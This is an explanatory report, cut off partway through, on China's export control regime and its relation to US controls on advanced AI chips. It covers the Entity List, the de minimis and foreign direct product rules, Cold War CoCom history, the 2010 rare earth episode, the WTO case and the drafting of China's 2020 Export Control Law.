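# China's export control regime and its relation to American export controls on advanced chips

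## Export controls and how American rules reach foreign-made chips

An export control is a state's ban on, or licence requirement for, sending particular goods, technology or services abroad. China's export control regime consists of the laws, lists and licences that govern what may leave the country and, increasingly, where it may go afterwards. China's first comprehensive statute, the Export Control Law, took effect only on 1 December 2020. For decades before that, China had been a target of other states' controls, chiefly American ones, and a persistent critic of them. In *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Xue Gong finds that the Chinese regime increasingly resembles the American system "that it was built to counter".

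The United States now restricts exports of advanced computer chips, and China restricts exports of rare earths and other minerals. A truce has suspended some of the measures on each side since the end of October 2025. Because the two countries' controls are similar, they can be used to test an old suspicion that states object to export controls only while they lack the power to impose them. That test requires knowing what China copied, so this section starts with the American rules, especially those that cover goods made entirely outside the United States.

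### Four questions about a shipment

An export control authority, in whatever country, wants to know four things: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the United States Commerce Department that runs export controls, puts the questions to exporters in almost those words in BIS's *Part 732*, its step-by-step guide to the regulations. (It has a fifth as well, about whether the recipient supports weapons programmes in some other way.)

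An exporter first finds the item on a control list, which describes goods by their technical properties. Many entries are dual-use items, meaning goods, technology or services with both civilian and military uses. Whether a listed item needs a licence, which is the government's permission for the transaction, depends on the destination country.

The third question concerns the end user, and the fourth concerns the end use. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes intermediaries such as freight forwarders. These two questions are the basis of the catch-all control, which requires a licence for goods that are not on any list because of who will receive them or how they will be used. BIS warns that even low-technology consumer goods may need a licence if the buyer or the purpose is prohibited. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current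 Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the standard example of American rules that require a licence for almost any item that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the standard officials use to review applications. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing the list of controlled items. BIS loosened its controls this way in January 2026, when it moved certain AI chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing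 Commodities*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the exporter must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient and meet requirements on independent testing and customer checks, and the new policy covers only chips exported from the United States.

American controls also cover re-export, which means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If a French company buys a controlled American machine and later wants to sell it to China, it may need permission from the American government as well as the French one. This is the simplest kind of extraterritorial control, an export control that applies to people or goods outside the state that imposes it. American law also counts some transfers within the United States as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to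 the colleague's country.

### The American system and its Entity List

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for these controls, which for years before had rested on the president's emergency economic powers. BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, purely commercial goods and some less sensitive military items. The State Department licenses exports of most weapons, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

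An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. The four questions then apply, though the item may not need a licence. If an item is not subject to the EAR, its owner has no obligations under them. Arguments about how far American export controls extend are therefore mostly about which foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR.

The Entity List, the best-known instrument in the regulations, concerns the third question. It dates from 1997 and names foreign parties that may receive controlled items only under licence. Officials can add a party only if they reasonably believe that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. This is a lower standard than proof of an offence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury,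 can add an entry by majority vote (BIS, 2025).

Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications, so listings can range from a near-total cutoff to much lighter restrictions. Standing exemptions called licence exceptions cover many exports that would otherwise need a licence, but BIS withdraws nearly all of them for listed parties, apart from a narrow allowance for the safety of civil aircraft in India and Pakistan. The list can also include an address alone, when several listed firms share a building or officials don't know the occupant's name. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, addresses whether a listing extends to a firm's subsidiaries.

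### The de minimis rule

American goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. BIS's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the regulations, sets that share at 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries, including Cuba and Iran. The share is calculated by dividing the value of the controlled American content by the value of the finished product.

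An American part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence to be shipped on its own to the product's destination. For example, a German company sells a laboratory instrument for $100,000. It contains American parts worth $40,000, of which $20,000 is sensors that would need a licence for China and $20,000 is pumps and cables that would not. For a sale to China, only the sensors count, so the controlled share is 20 percent. That is below the threshold, so the instrument is not subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule. If the sensors cost $26,000 at the same sale price, the share would be 26 percent, and the whole instrument, not just its sensors, would be subject to the EAR. For a sale to Cuba, which is under embargo, the pumps and cables would need a licence too, so the original instrument's controlled share would be 40 percent, above the 10 percent limit.

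The company does this calculation itself and keeps the records. It must use fair market prices so that it can't reduce the share by buying parts cheaply from an affiliated firm.

For some items the threshold is zero. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China are subject to the EAR if they contain even one American integrated circuit of a listed kind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November 2026, there has also been no minimum for American AI chips when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The zero threshold for one type of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light, lapses if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the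 American rule for that machine works as a backstop to allied controls. China's suspended rare earth order of October 2025 set its own content threshold at 0.1 percent.

A manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by buying fewer American parts. The regulations also do not count technology used to design or produce a foreign product as content of that product, so a chip made on American machines may have no American content under the rule.

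### The foreign direct product rule

Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made product falls under American law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Exporters apply the rule after the de minimis test, and it can still cover a product that passes that test. The rule has several versions, including one for advanced computing, and each applies to its own set of products and destinations.

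A company in South Korea designs the chip. Its engineers are Korean, and suppose that neither their software nor their technology is American. While the chip is only a design, American law has no hold on it. (Had the engineers used American software or technology of the listed kinds, the chip might already count as its "direct product", the immediate result of using it.)

The company sends the design to a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Machines there build the circuits on a silicon wafer by lithography, etching and depositing thin films. Some of the machines are American, and others may come from foreign factories that relied on American technology. The American rule covers what a foreign plant makes if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential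 to production, including testing equipment, so one machine made directly from that technology or software is enough to bring the line's chips under the rule.

The chip must also be of a kind that this version of the rule names. A simple washing-machine controller from the same foundry would not qualify, but an AI chip does if it exceeds the performance thresholds that BIS first set in October 2022. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips leaving a foundry are controlled data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise, so foundries have little room for doubt in borderline cases.

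This version has applied to chips bound for any destination since January 2025, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026. The Korean chip is therefore subject to the EAR as it leaves the foundry, wherever it is being shipped.

Whether the chip needs a licence depends on where it goes and who buys it. It does not need one to return to South Korea for a Korean customer. If the designer then sells it to a company in Shanghai, the shipment from South Korea to China is a re-export, and the Korean seller has to apply to BIS. The relaxed policy of January 2026 would not help, since it covers only exports from the United States. Delivering the chip to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Frankfurt would not help either. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the licence requirement applies to any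 company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The chain involves no American seller, part or port, and its only American element is the technology behind a machine used to make the chip.

Other versions of the rule depend on the buyer. If a party's Entity List entry carries one of certain footnotes, a much wider range of foreign-made goods becomes subject to the EAR in any deal involving that party. Another version covers foreign chipmaking equipment bound for China that contains a chip from a plant using American technology. Allen and Goldston conclude that "effectively all chips on earth" count as American for this purpose. This is because hardly any chip factory runs without American equipment.

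The same fact largely explains why a Korean or Taiwanese company would obey. BIS has limited means of policing a foreign factory, and its officials abroad must take account of local law. But it can put the company on the Entity List, and a foundry that loses its supply of American machines, spare parts and software is in serious trouble. In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatens foreign evaders with Entity List placement and temporary export prohibitions. An identical rule would achieve very little for a state whose technology no foreign factory needed.

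### Why chips and minerals

Advanced chips matter to AI because developers train a large model by running an enormous number of calculations across thousands of processors at once, and then need more processors to serve the finished model to users. A developer with older chips can do the same work, but more slowly and at a higher cost in machines and electricity. In justifying its rule, BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and that support cyber-espionage, sabotage of networks and disinformation. BIS is describing what such models could do rather than documented uses. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies from the new data-centre control because it considers them less of a threat. Chips are also a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that so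 few suppliers control that they can cut others off. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced AI chips require, and foundries in Taiwan make most of those chips. The United States is strong in chip design and several kinds of equipment, but it does not control every stage, so it needs either allied cooperation or rules that bind allied firms. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the task in December 2024 as making sure that "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

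Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. Those magnets turn electric current into precise movement in car motors, disk drives, factory robots and the fins that steer missiles. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep them working at high temperatures, which matters in aircraft and weapons. Chipmakers also use rare earths to polish wafers, to coat the inside of etching machines and in the magnets of their equipment's motors. Gallium, germanium and antimony are minor metals, which the world produces in small amounts and mostly as by-products of other metals. Gallium goes into radar and power chips, germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony into ammunition and night-vision detectors. Factories need only tiny quantities of these materials, which account for a small part of the finished product's cost, but production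 stops without them. China controls this chokepoint largely alone. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by RSIS, it refines about 91 percent of magnet rare earths and makes about 94 percent of permanent magnets. China dominates processing more than mining, so a new mine in another country does little to reduce dependence on China until someone also builds a refinery and a magnet plant.

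## China as a target and critic of export controls, 1949 to 2017

### CoCom and the China differential

The first American controls on trade with Communist China were fairly mild. In 1949 the Truman administration expected Beijing and Moscow to fall out and wanted to encourage them to. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, the policy paper NSC/41 advised against severe restrictions because its drafters doubted that the allies, above all Britain, would join in, and feared that a hard line would push China towards the Soviet Union. In the same year the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods that members would not sell freely to the Soviet bloc.

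The Korean War led to much stricter controls on trade with China. Chinese troops entered Korea in late 1950, and by December the United States had imposed a complete embargo on China. The United Nations General Assembly recommended its own embargo in May 1951, by 47 votes to none with eight abstentions. In 1952 CoCom's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union. This gap, known as the "China differential", covered hundreds of items that a British or Japanese firm could sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. A China Committee within CoCom administered it. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes an American policy statement of July 1953 that justified treating China differently on the grounds that it "is a military aggressor".

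After the fighting in Korea stopped that month, most of the allies wanted to end the differential. Members could request one-time exceptions to ship embargoed goods, and did so increasingly often. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, valued the exceptions presented at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Kalijarvi warned the secretary of state that the issue threatened to divide the United States from Britain and France, and recommended a bargain in which the allies would relax some controls on China and tighten some on the Soviet bloc.

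After three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Britain acted without waiting for a bargain. On 30 May 1957, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would "adopt the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc". According to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, the opposition's main complaint was that the decision had taken more than three years. Other members of the committee soon followed Britain, as Lloyd had predicted. President Eisenhower offered little resistance. An editor's note to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* records that he told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential between the China and Soviet bloc controls, but did not call for its complete removal.

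The American Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. In a memorandum that Gray quotes, they defended the differential that June as a means "to retard [China's] industrial growth" and its conversion into military power. This aim was much broader than keeping weapons out of Chinese hands, and the United States pursued it with its own embargo until 1971.

The trade figures in Gray's account suggest that NSC/41's drafters were right to worry. Non-communist countries accounted for 71 percent of China's trade in 1950 and 26 percent in 1954, while the Soviet Union accounted for 54.8 percent in 1952. The controls don't fully explain this shift, because Beijing had already chosen to lean towards Moscow. But Moscow also cut China off from technology it was counting on. It refused to help with several industrial projects, including a steel plant in Wuhan, and in July 1960 it withdrew all its advisers and technicians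 from China.

### From embargo to preferential treatment

Some histories date the end of the differential to 1957 and others to the 1970s because there were two differentials. In *Computers for China*, the historian Bingyi Gong (2025) explains that CoCom introduced the second, much smaller one in 1968–69, when members simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, hoping to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. By then Japan, Britain and France were competing for Chinese orders and resented the American restrictions, which went well beyond CoCom's.

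President Nixon lifted the American embargo in April 1971, as part of an approach to Beijing that also pacified the allies. CoCom abolished its China Committee in January 1972 after Japan proposed doing so. By March 1975 its members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the second differential, leaving only computers. Chinese planners wanted computers for weather forecasting and oil exploration, but American officials feared they would improve warheads and missiles. A Japanese firm had suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take computers to China as gifts on his visit in September 1972. Tanaka's government liked the idea but couldn't get CoCom to approve it.

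After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American policy shifted from treating China and the Soviet Union equally to favouring China. In November 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the licensing group that included the NATO countries. *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* says this dramatically raised the volume and sophistication of goods available for export. CoCom followed in 1985 with the "China Green Line", which let members export certain advanced technology to China without unanimous approval. According to Gray, 95 percent of the licence applications that the United States sent to CoCom that year concerned China.

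American officials knew they were taking a risk. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a study for Congress, said that China might become a constructive trading and strategic partner but might also take a different course.

The Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 ended China's preferential treatment. The United States stopped arms transfers, suspended export licences for satellites and other dual-use items, and restricted crime-control equipment, while CoCom postponed further relaxation. Ordinary trade kept growing. CoCom dissolved in 1994, having lost its main target. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide on licences at their own discretion, replaced it in 1996 for conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, the countries of concern were Iran, Iraq,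 North Korea and Libya, so China was not a declared target. The United States nonetheless kept special limits on China. In 2007 the Bush administration tightened controls on items for Chinese military use and, in the same package, created a programme to ease shipments to trusted Chinese companies.

### Outside the clubs, and the first Chinese rules

Supplier states coordinate export controls through four groups. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but remained outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (which deals with chemical and biological weapons) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. In a study for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues attribute China's absence from these three groups to members' concerns about its missile sales, its chemical and biological capabilities, and its exports of sensitive conventional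 and dual-use technology.

Beijing regarded its exclusion as discriminatory. Qiao-Franco and colleagues find that it fed a suspicion that the regimes served to keep technology from China, whatever their stated purpose. China responded, often with Russian support, by promoting a "Peaceful Uses" agenda at the UN General Assembly, which held that non-proliferation controls should not obstruct civilian access to technology. The complaint had some historical basis, since the Joint Chiefs had named industrial growth as the target in 1957. But members were also genuinely worried about Chinese missile exports, and China's poor record as a supplier made it hard to admit to a group that depended on trust.

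China was also writing its own export controls during these years. It issued rules on chemicals in 1995, nuclear exports in 1997 and nuclear dual-use items in 1998. In 2002 it added regulations on missile technology and dual-use biological agents, and further rules on chemicals. Exporters of listed items had to obtain a licence and show who the end user was. Under the missile regulation, the foreign buyer also had to promise not to put the item to another use or pass it to a third party without Beijing's consent. A catch-all provision covered unlisted items that an exporter knew would go into a missile programme. Several parts of the later system were in place by 2002, though the duty on re-export depended on the buyer's promise and covered only a narrow class of goods.

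China's own export control rules were meant to prevent weapons proliferation. Svetlicinii and Wen, in *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items*, trace them to China's international obligations. Qiao-Franco and colleagues add that Beijing wanted to be seen as a responsible power and shared other governments' fears about terrorism after 2001. Chinese officials could therefore object to Western controls without rejecting export controls in general. They objected to restrictions that covered civilian industry as well as weapons, or that singled out China.

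### Rare earth quotas and the 2010 dispute with Japan

China's restrictions on rare earths began separately, as industrial policy. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, describes how the government moved from encouraging exports to restricting them. In 1985 it began refunding value-added tax to rare earth exporters. It introduced export quotas in 1999 to control total production and curb smuggling, abolished the tax refund in 2005 and imposed export duties in 2007. It cut the quotas every year from 2005 to 2010, with a particularly sharp cut in July 2010. The government wanted less pollution from mining and more magnet and component factories inside China. By 2010 the country produced about 97 percent of the world's rare earths.

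On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies began reporting that their rare earth shipments were not leaving Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on about 24 September. Some shipments resumed within days, but traders reported delays into mid-November. The Chinese government denied that there was an embargo and published no order.

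Whether China embargoed rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 is still contested. A widely cited chart by the US Congressional Research Service shows these exports falling sharply that October and November and recovering in December. *The Scramble for Critical Raw Materials* (Evenett and Fritz, 2023) checks the embargo claim against United Nations data on Japan's recorded imports from China. Those data show a sharp fall in the same two months, but similar falls occurred at least three more times by 2013, and nobody alleged an embargo then.

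The monthly figures give the value of the trade, so they can hide a cut in supply. If China halves the tonnage and the price doubles, the value doesn't change. Evenett and Fritz therefore compared importers' shares, which a price rise should leave roughly unchanged because it affects all the buyers at once. They took the rare earths that China sent to a group of Western importers (the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia), calculated each importer's share for every month from 2010 to 2019, and divided it by that importer's median share over the decade. Japan's typical share was about half, so a fall to 10 percent in some month would give a ratio of 0.2, a sign that China might be singling Japan out.

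Evenett and Fritz found few drops of that size for Japan or any other G7 member. Over three-month periods, Britain was the only G7 member whose share fell 75 percent or more below normal, and it did so twice. Australia's share was far more erratic, but Australia buys less than 1 percent of the group's total, so a single cargo can change its share sharply. They call the embargo story "folklore" and conclude that the data do not show China singling out Japan.

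The test is good at detecting a long, severe cutoff aimed at one country, but the reported stoppage lasted only from 21 September to mid-November. That period includes one complete calendar month, October, so a three-month average would dilute the effect, and cargo already at sea would obscure it further. The shares would also change little if shipments to other buyers slowed at the same time, as the *New York Times* reported that some cargoes for the United States and Europe did that October. Wang and colleagues add that the trade categories combine cheap light rare earths with the scarce heavy ones that matter most to manufacturers.

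Wang and colleagues rely instead on what people in the trade said at the time. In a Japanese government survey in late September, all 31 firms that confirmed they dealt in rare earths reported obstacles to exports. An executive at a producer in China told the newspaper *Asahi* that customs officials had given instructions to stop exports until the 29th. The July quota cut does not explain such a sudden halt well, because industry observers expected the quotas to last until at least late October. Some of this testimony comes from one side of the dispute, but Wang and colleagues also cite a 2012 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which acknowledged that China had halted shipments.

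*Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (King and Armstrong, 2013) questioned the ban, and a study of imports at four Japanese ports, cited by Evenett and Fritz, found the case for an embargo unproven. Even so, an unannounced stoppage of some weeks probably did happen, because the timing and the testimony are hard to explain otherwise and the customs data are too coarse to rule it out. It is less certain who ordered it. Japanese officials believed that the order came from the central government, while China's commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism.

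The episode had lasting effects whatever its cause. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), an essay from the French international relations institute Ifri, describes a stoppage of nearly two months that threatened vital Japanese industries. Ifri calculates from Japanese customs records that Japan bought 82 percent of its rare earths directly from China in 2010. By early October that year, Tokyo was discussing new mines with Mongolia. In Evenett and Fritz's figures, China's share of Japanese rare earth imports averaged 39 percent in 2015–19, about half its level in the decade to 2010.

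### The WTO case

In March 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's published export restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their complaint covered duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and limits on which companies could export under the quotas. It did not cover the alleged embargo. The quotas applied to buyers in all countries and had existed for more than a decade before the collision, so RSIS is wrong to describe them as a response to the dispute, aimed mainly at Japan.

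The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods, prohibits export quotas in most circumstances but does not prohibit export duties. When China joined the WTO in 2001, however, it promised to abolish export duties on all but 84 listed products, and rare earths were not on the list. Few other members had accepted so strict a commitment.

China defended the duties as a way to protect public health from mining pollution. The WTO panel held that the GATT's health exception did not apply to China's separate promise on duties, and that even if it did, China had not shown that the duties were necessary to protect health.

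China defended the quotas under another exception, which allows measures to conserve natural resources that can run out, but only if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. If a country still mines 100 tonnes but cuts exports from 40 to 30, it conserves nothing and leaves 10 more tonnes for its own factories. China pointed out that it also capped mining and production. The panel accepted that China had the right to a conservation policy, but found that these caps did not restrain Chinese users in a way comparable to the quotas' effect on foreign users. It concluded that the quotas served industrial policy by securing supplies for Chinese manufacturers. The panel ruled against China in March 2014, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result in August. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015 and the duties that May.

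The ruling left China free to limit mining, provided it didn't favour domestic buyers. It also did not affect the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supplying the military and an emergency in international relations. This wording gives a government much more room for judgement than the conservation exception does, though how much is disputed. The United States had long maintained that the judgement belonged to the government alone.

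RSIS considers the 2014 defeat a major lesson for Beijing, which now presents trade restrictions as security regulation under published rules. This is an inference from China's later conduct, and the growing conflict with Washington would have pushed Chinese policy towards security anyway. But the legal justification has clearly changed. China defended its rare earth quotas as environmental protection, whereas the Export Control Law of 2020 bases controls on national security and national interests.

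## Huawei and the writing of China's Export Control Law, 2018 to 2021

### The ZTE ban and the rules against Huawei

In March 2017 ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, settled American charges that it had illegally supplied equipment to Iran and North Korea. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Terminates Denial Order* (2018) puts the penalties it paid at $892 million. BIS also issued a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from receiving anything subject to the EAR, but suspended it provided that ZTE committed no further violations. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the order because ZTE had falsely told American officials that it had disciplined, or would discipline, many of the employees responsible for the violations.

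American firms could no longer sell ZTE even off-the-shelf components and commercial software. According to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), the order threatened to put the company out of business. BIS lifted it on 13 July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow. ZTE also replaced its entire board and senior leadership and let in a compliance team, and BIS kept a new denial order in reserve for ten years, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) records.

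Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, designed its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, but depended on foreign foundries to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the foundries could still supply it as long as their chips stayed below the de minimis threshold. BIS ended this on 15 May 2020 with a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. Foreign manufacturers now needed an American licence to supply certain items that Huawei had "produced or developed", as JD Supra's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule* (2020) explains. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other firms, so BIS extended the rule to those chips in August. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended a temporary licence that had softened the original listing. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that made HiSilicon's most advanced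 chips, stopped deliveries in mid-September.

Chinese leaders drew two conclusions from these cases. In May 2018, six weeks after the ZTE ban, Xi Jinping told China's leading scientists that the country could not obtain core technologies by asking, paying or begging for them, and would have to develop its own. In an April 2020 speech, which the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published that November, he argued that China should also make international production chains more dependent on it, to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. He spoke five weeks before the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, while the pandemic was also disrupting supply chains. Using other countries' dependence as a deterrent required a legal means of withholding exports, and the draft Export Control Law was already before the legislature.

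### Four versions of the law

Drafting of the law began in 2016, according to Steptoe's *China's First Export Control Statute May Be Around the Corner*, so it was not originally a response to the Huawei case. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which licenses exports of dual-use items, opened a draft for public comment in June 2017, ten months before the ZTE ban. But BIS had put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016, so Chinese officials already had some idea of what American controls could do.

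In its drafting note, *中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案征求意见稿）起草说明*, MOFCOM gave mostly domestic reasons for the law. The existing regulations were old and had low legal rank, and investigators lacked the powers to pursue some offences. MOFCOM also wanted to borrow mature foreign practice. It listed protecting "important strategic scarce resources" among the law's purposes, alongside counterterrorism and non-proliferation. China had lost the WTO case over its rare earth quotas three years earlier, and the inclusion of resources suggests that officials were already thinking of justifying mineral controls on security grounds.

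An early draft did contain a de minimis clause, as reported. It was Article 64 of MOFCOM's 2017 text, *中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案征求意见稿）*. The law would have applied whenever anyone abroad sent another country either a controlled Chinese item or a foreign product in which such items exceeded a set share of the value. The draft left the percentage to the State Council, China's cabinet, or the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The American rule has the same structure but specifies the percentage. The draft had no counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule. A separate article allowed controls on any goods in wartime or another emergency in international relations, a phrase that closely follows the GATT's security exception.

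The clause had been removed by the time the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, first considered the law in December 2019. Only the word "re-export" remained, undefined, in an article about goods in transit. The table shows this and four other provisions across the versions.

| Provision | June 2017 | December 2019 | July 2020 | Final text, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
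| Re-export | Covers controlled items and foreign products containing a set share of them | One undefined word | One undefined word | One undefined word |
| Retaliation | Against "discriminatory" controls | None | None | Against "abuse" of controls |
| Liability of people abroad | No separate article | No separate article | Article 44 | Article 44 |
| Checks on end users | Officials may visit them | Officials assess documents | "Inspection", place unstated | "Inspection", place unstated |
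| Grounds for control | Security and "development interests" | Mostly security alone | Mostly security alone | Security and "interests" |

The explanation published with the December 2019 draft in the National People's Congress' *出口管制法（草案）征求意见* gives no reason for dropping the de minimis clause, but lawyers and business groups have offered some. Zhao (2020), a Chinese lawyer, suggested in *China New Draft Export Control Law* that Beijing was showing restraint in the trade war. Zhao added that such a rule is hard to enforce and could hurt Chinese exports, since foreign manufacturers might avoid Chinese parts. MOFCOM later left re-export controls out of its first draft of implementing regulations as well, and GDLSK, in *China Issues the First Implementing Regulations in Draft Form*, likewise suspected that China could not have enforced them.

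Foreign industry had also lobbied over the law. Japanese associations sent a joint letter in December 2017, and 14 American, European and Japanese associations sent another in March 2018. The German industry federation BDI wrote in its position paper *China's Export Control* (2020) that China had responded to some extent to companies' comments. In its comments on the draft law, *美中贸易全国委员会关于《中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案）》的反馈意见* (2020), the US-China Business Council welcomed the removal of both the retaliation clause and the references to development interests.

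These explanations are compatible, and the timing gives some support to the one about restraint, because Washington and Beijing had agreed on the first phase of a trade deal two weeks before the draft appeared. If the explanation about enforcement is right, China put off an extraterritorial rule because it could not yet enforce it abroad. But Beijing had not renounced the idea. The official explanation describes the draft as covering re-export so as to leave no gaps, and complains that China's existing controls were not fully reciprocal or balanced with those of other states. Zhao said that the rule might return in regulations, as did Covington's *China Releases Second Draft of Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2020), and it returned in Article 49 of the Dual-Use Regulation of 2024.

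The December 2019 draft was milder towards foreigners than the 2017 version, which makes it hard to see as a response to American measures, though WilmerHale's *China Publishes Draft Export Control Law* (2020) interprets it that way. The later changes look much more like a response. The Standing Committee held its second reading at the end of June 2020, six weeks after the new rule on Huawei, and the resulting draft included Article 44 on the liability of people abroad. In October, after BIS had widened the Huawei rule, legislators restored the retaliation clause, put "interests" back beside "security" in several articles, and added technical data to the controlled items. Some legislators asked for source code and algorithms to be included, citing 5G and quantum communications, according to Hogan Lovells' *Final version of China's Export Control Law will take effect* (2020).

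The Standing Committee adopted the law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, saw the restored clause as clearly a countermeasure to the Entity List and American sanctions. It also complained in *中国輸出管理法の成立・施行について* (2020) that legislators had largely ignored three rounds of joint comments from industry. American pressure in 2020 therefore seems to explain the law's retaliatory parts but not its basic design, most of which was already in the 2017 draft.

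### What the law controls

Article 2 of the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020, official English text) covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items and any other goods, technologies or services related to national security and interests or to international obligations, including technical data about them. The category of other items is so open that officials can control things with no military use. Article 3 widens it further by tying export control to Xi's "holistic view of national security". CISTEC points out that this concept covers politics, the economy, resources, technology, information and religion as well as defence.

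Article 2 also defines an export as either the transfer of a controlled item out of China or its provision by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreign one. The second definition does not say where this must happen, and it resembles the American rule on showing technology to foreign colleagues. It could cover a Chinese engineer in Shanghai who shares controlled drawings with a Japanese manager in the same factory, and perhaps also a Chinese company's laboratory in Germany. Business groups asked repeatedly whether it covered foreign employees inside China, but the legislature passed the law without answering.

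Under Articles 4 and 9, officials draw up and publish lists of controlled items. Article 9 also lets them impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items. When the period ends, they must assess the control and then end it, extend it or move the item onto a permanent list. The article sets no limit on the number of extensions. Article 10 allows outright bans on exporting an item, either altogether or only to a particular country, organisation or person.

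Article 12 requires a licence for all listed items and for those under temporary control. It also has a catch-all for unlisted items, which is far broader than the one in the 2002 missile regulation. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that an unlisted item may endanger national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or be used for terrorism. Suppose a factory in Ningbo sells ordinary electric pumps to a foreign shipyard. If MOFCOM notifies the factory that sales to this shipyard may harm the national interest, it needs a licence for them from then on, even though the pumps are unlisted and have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

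Officials judge applications against eight factors in Article 13:

- national security and interests
- international obligations and commitments
- the type of export
- the sensitivity of the item
- the destination
- the end user and end use
- the exporter's credit record
- anything else that laws and regulations prescribe

The article sets no weights and no presumption for or against approval. The December 2019 draft put international obligations first. The 2017 draft included the state of market supply and required officials to consider industrial competitiveness when they drew up the lists. The final text omits both, but "interests" is broad enough to cover them.

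### Foreign buyers and people abroad

An exporter must submit a certificate from the buyer or the buyer's government stating the item's end user and end use. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item to anyone else without Chinese consent. The 2002 rules had applied this duty to missile technology, and the law extends it to all controlled items.

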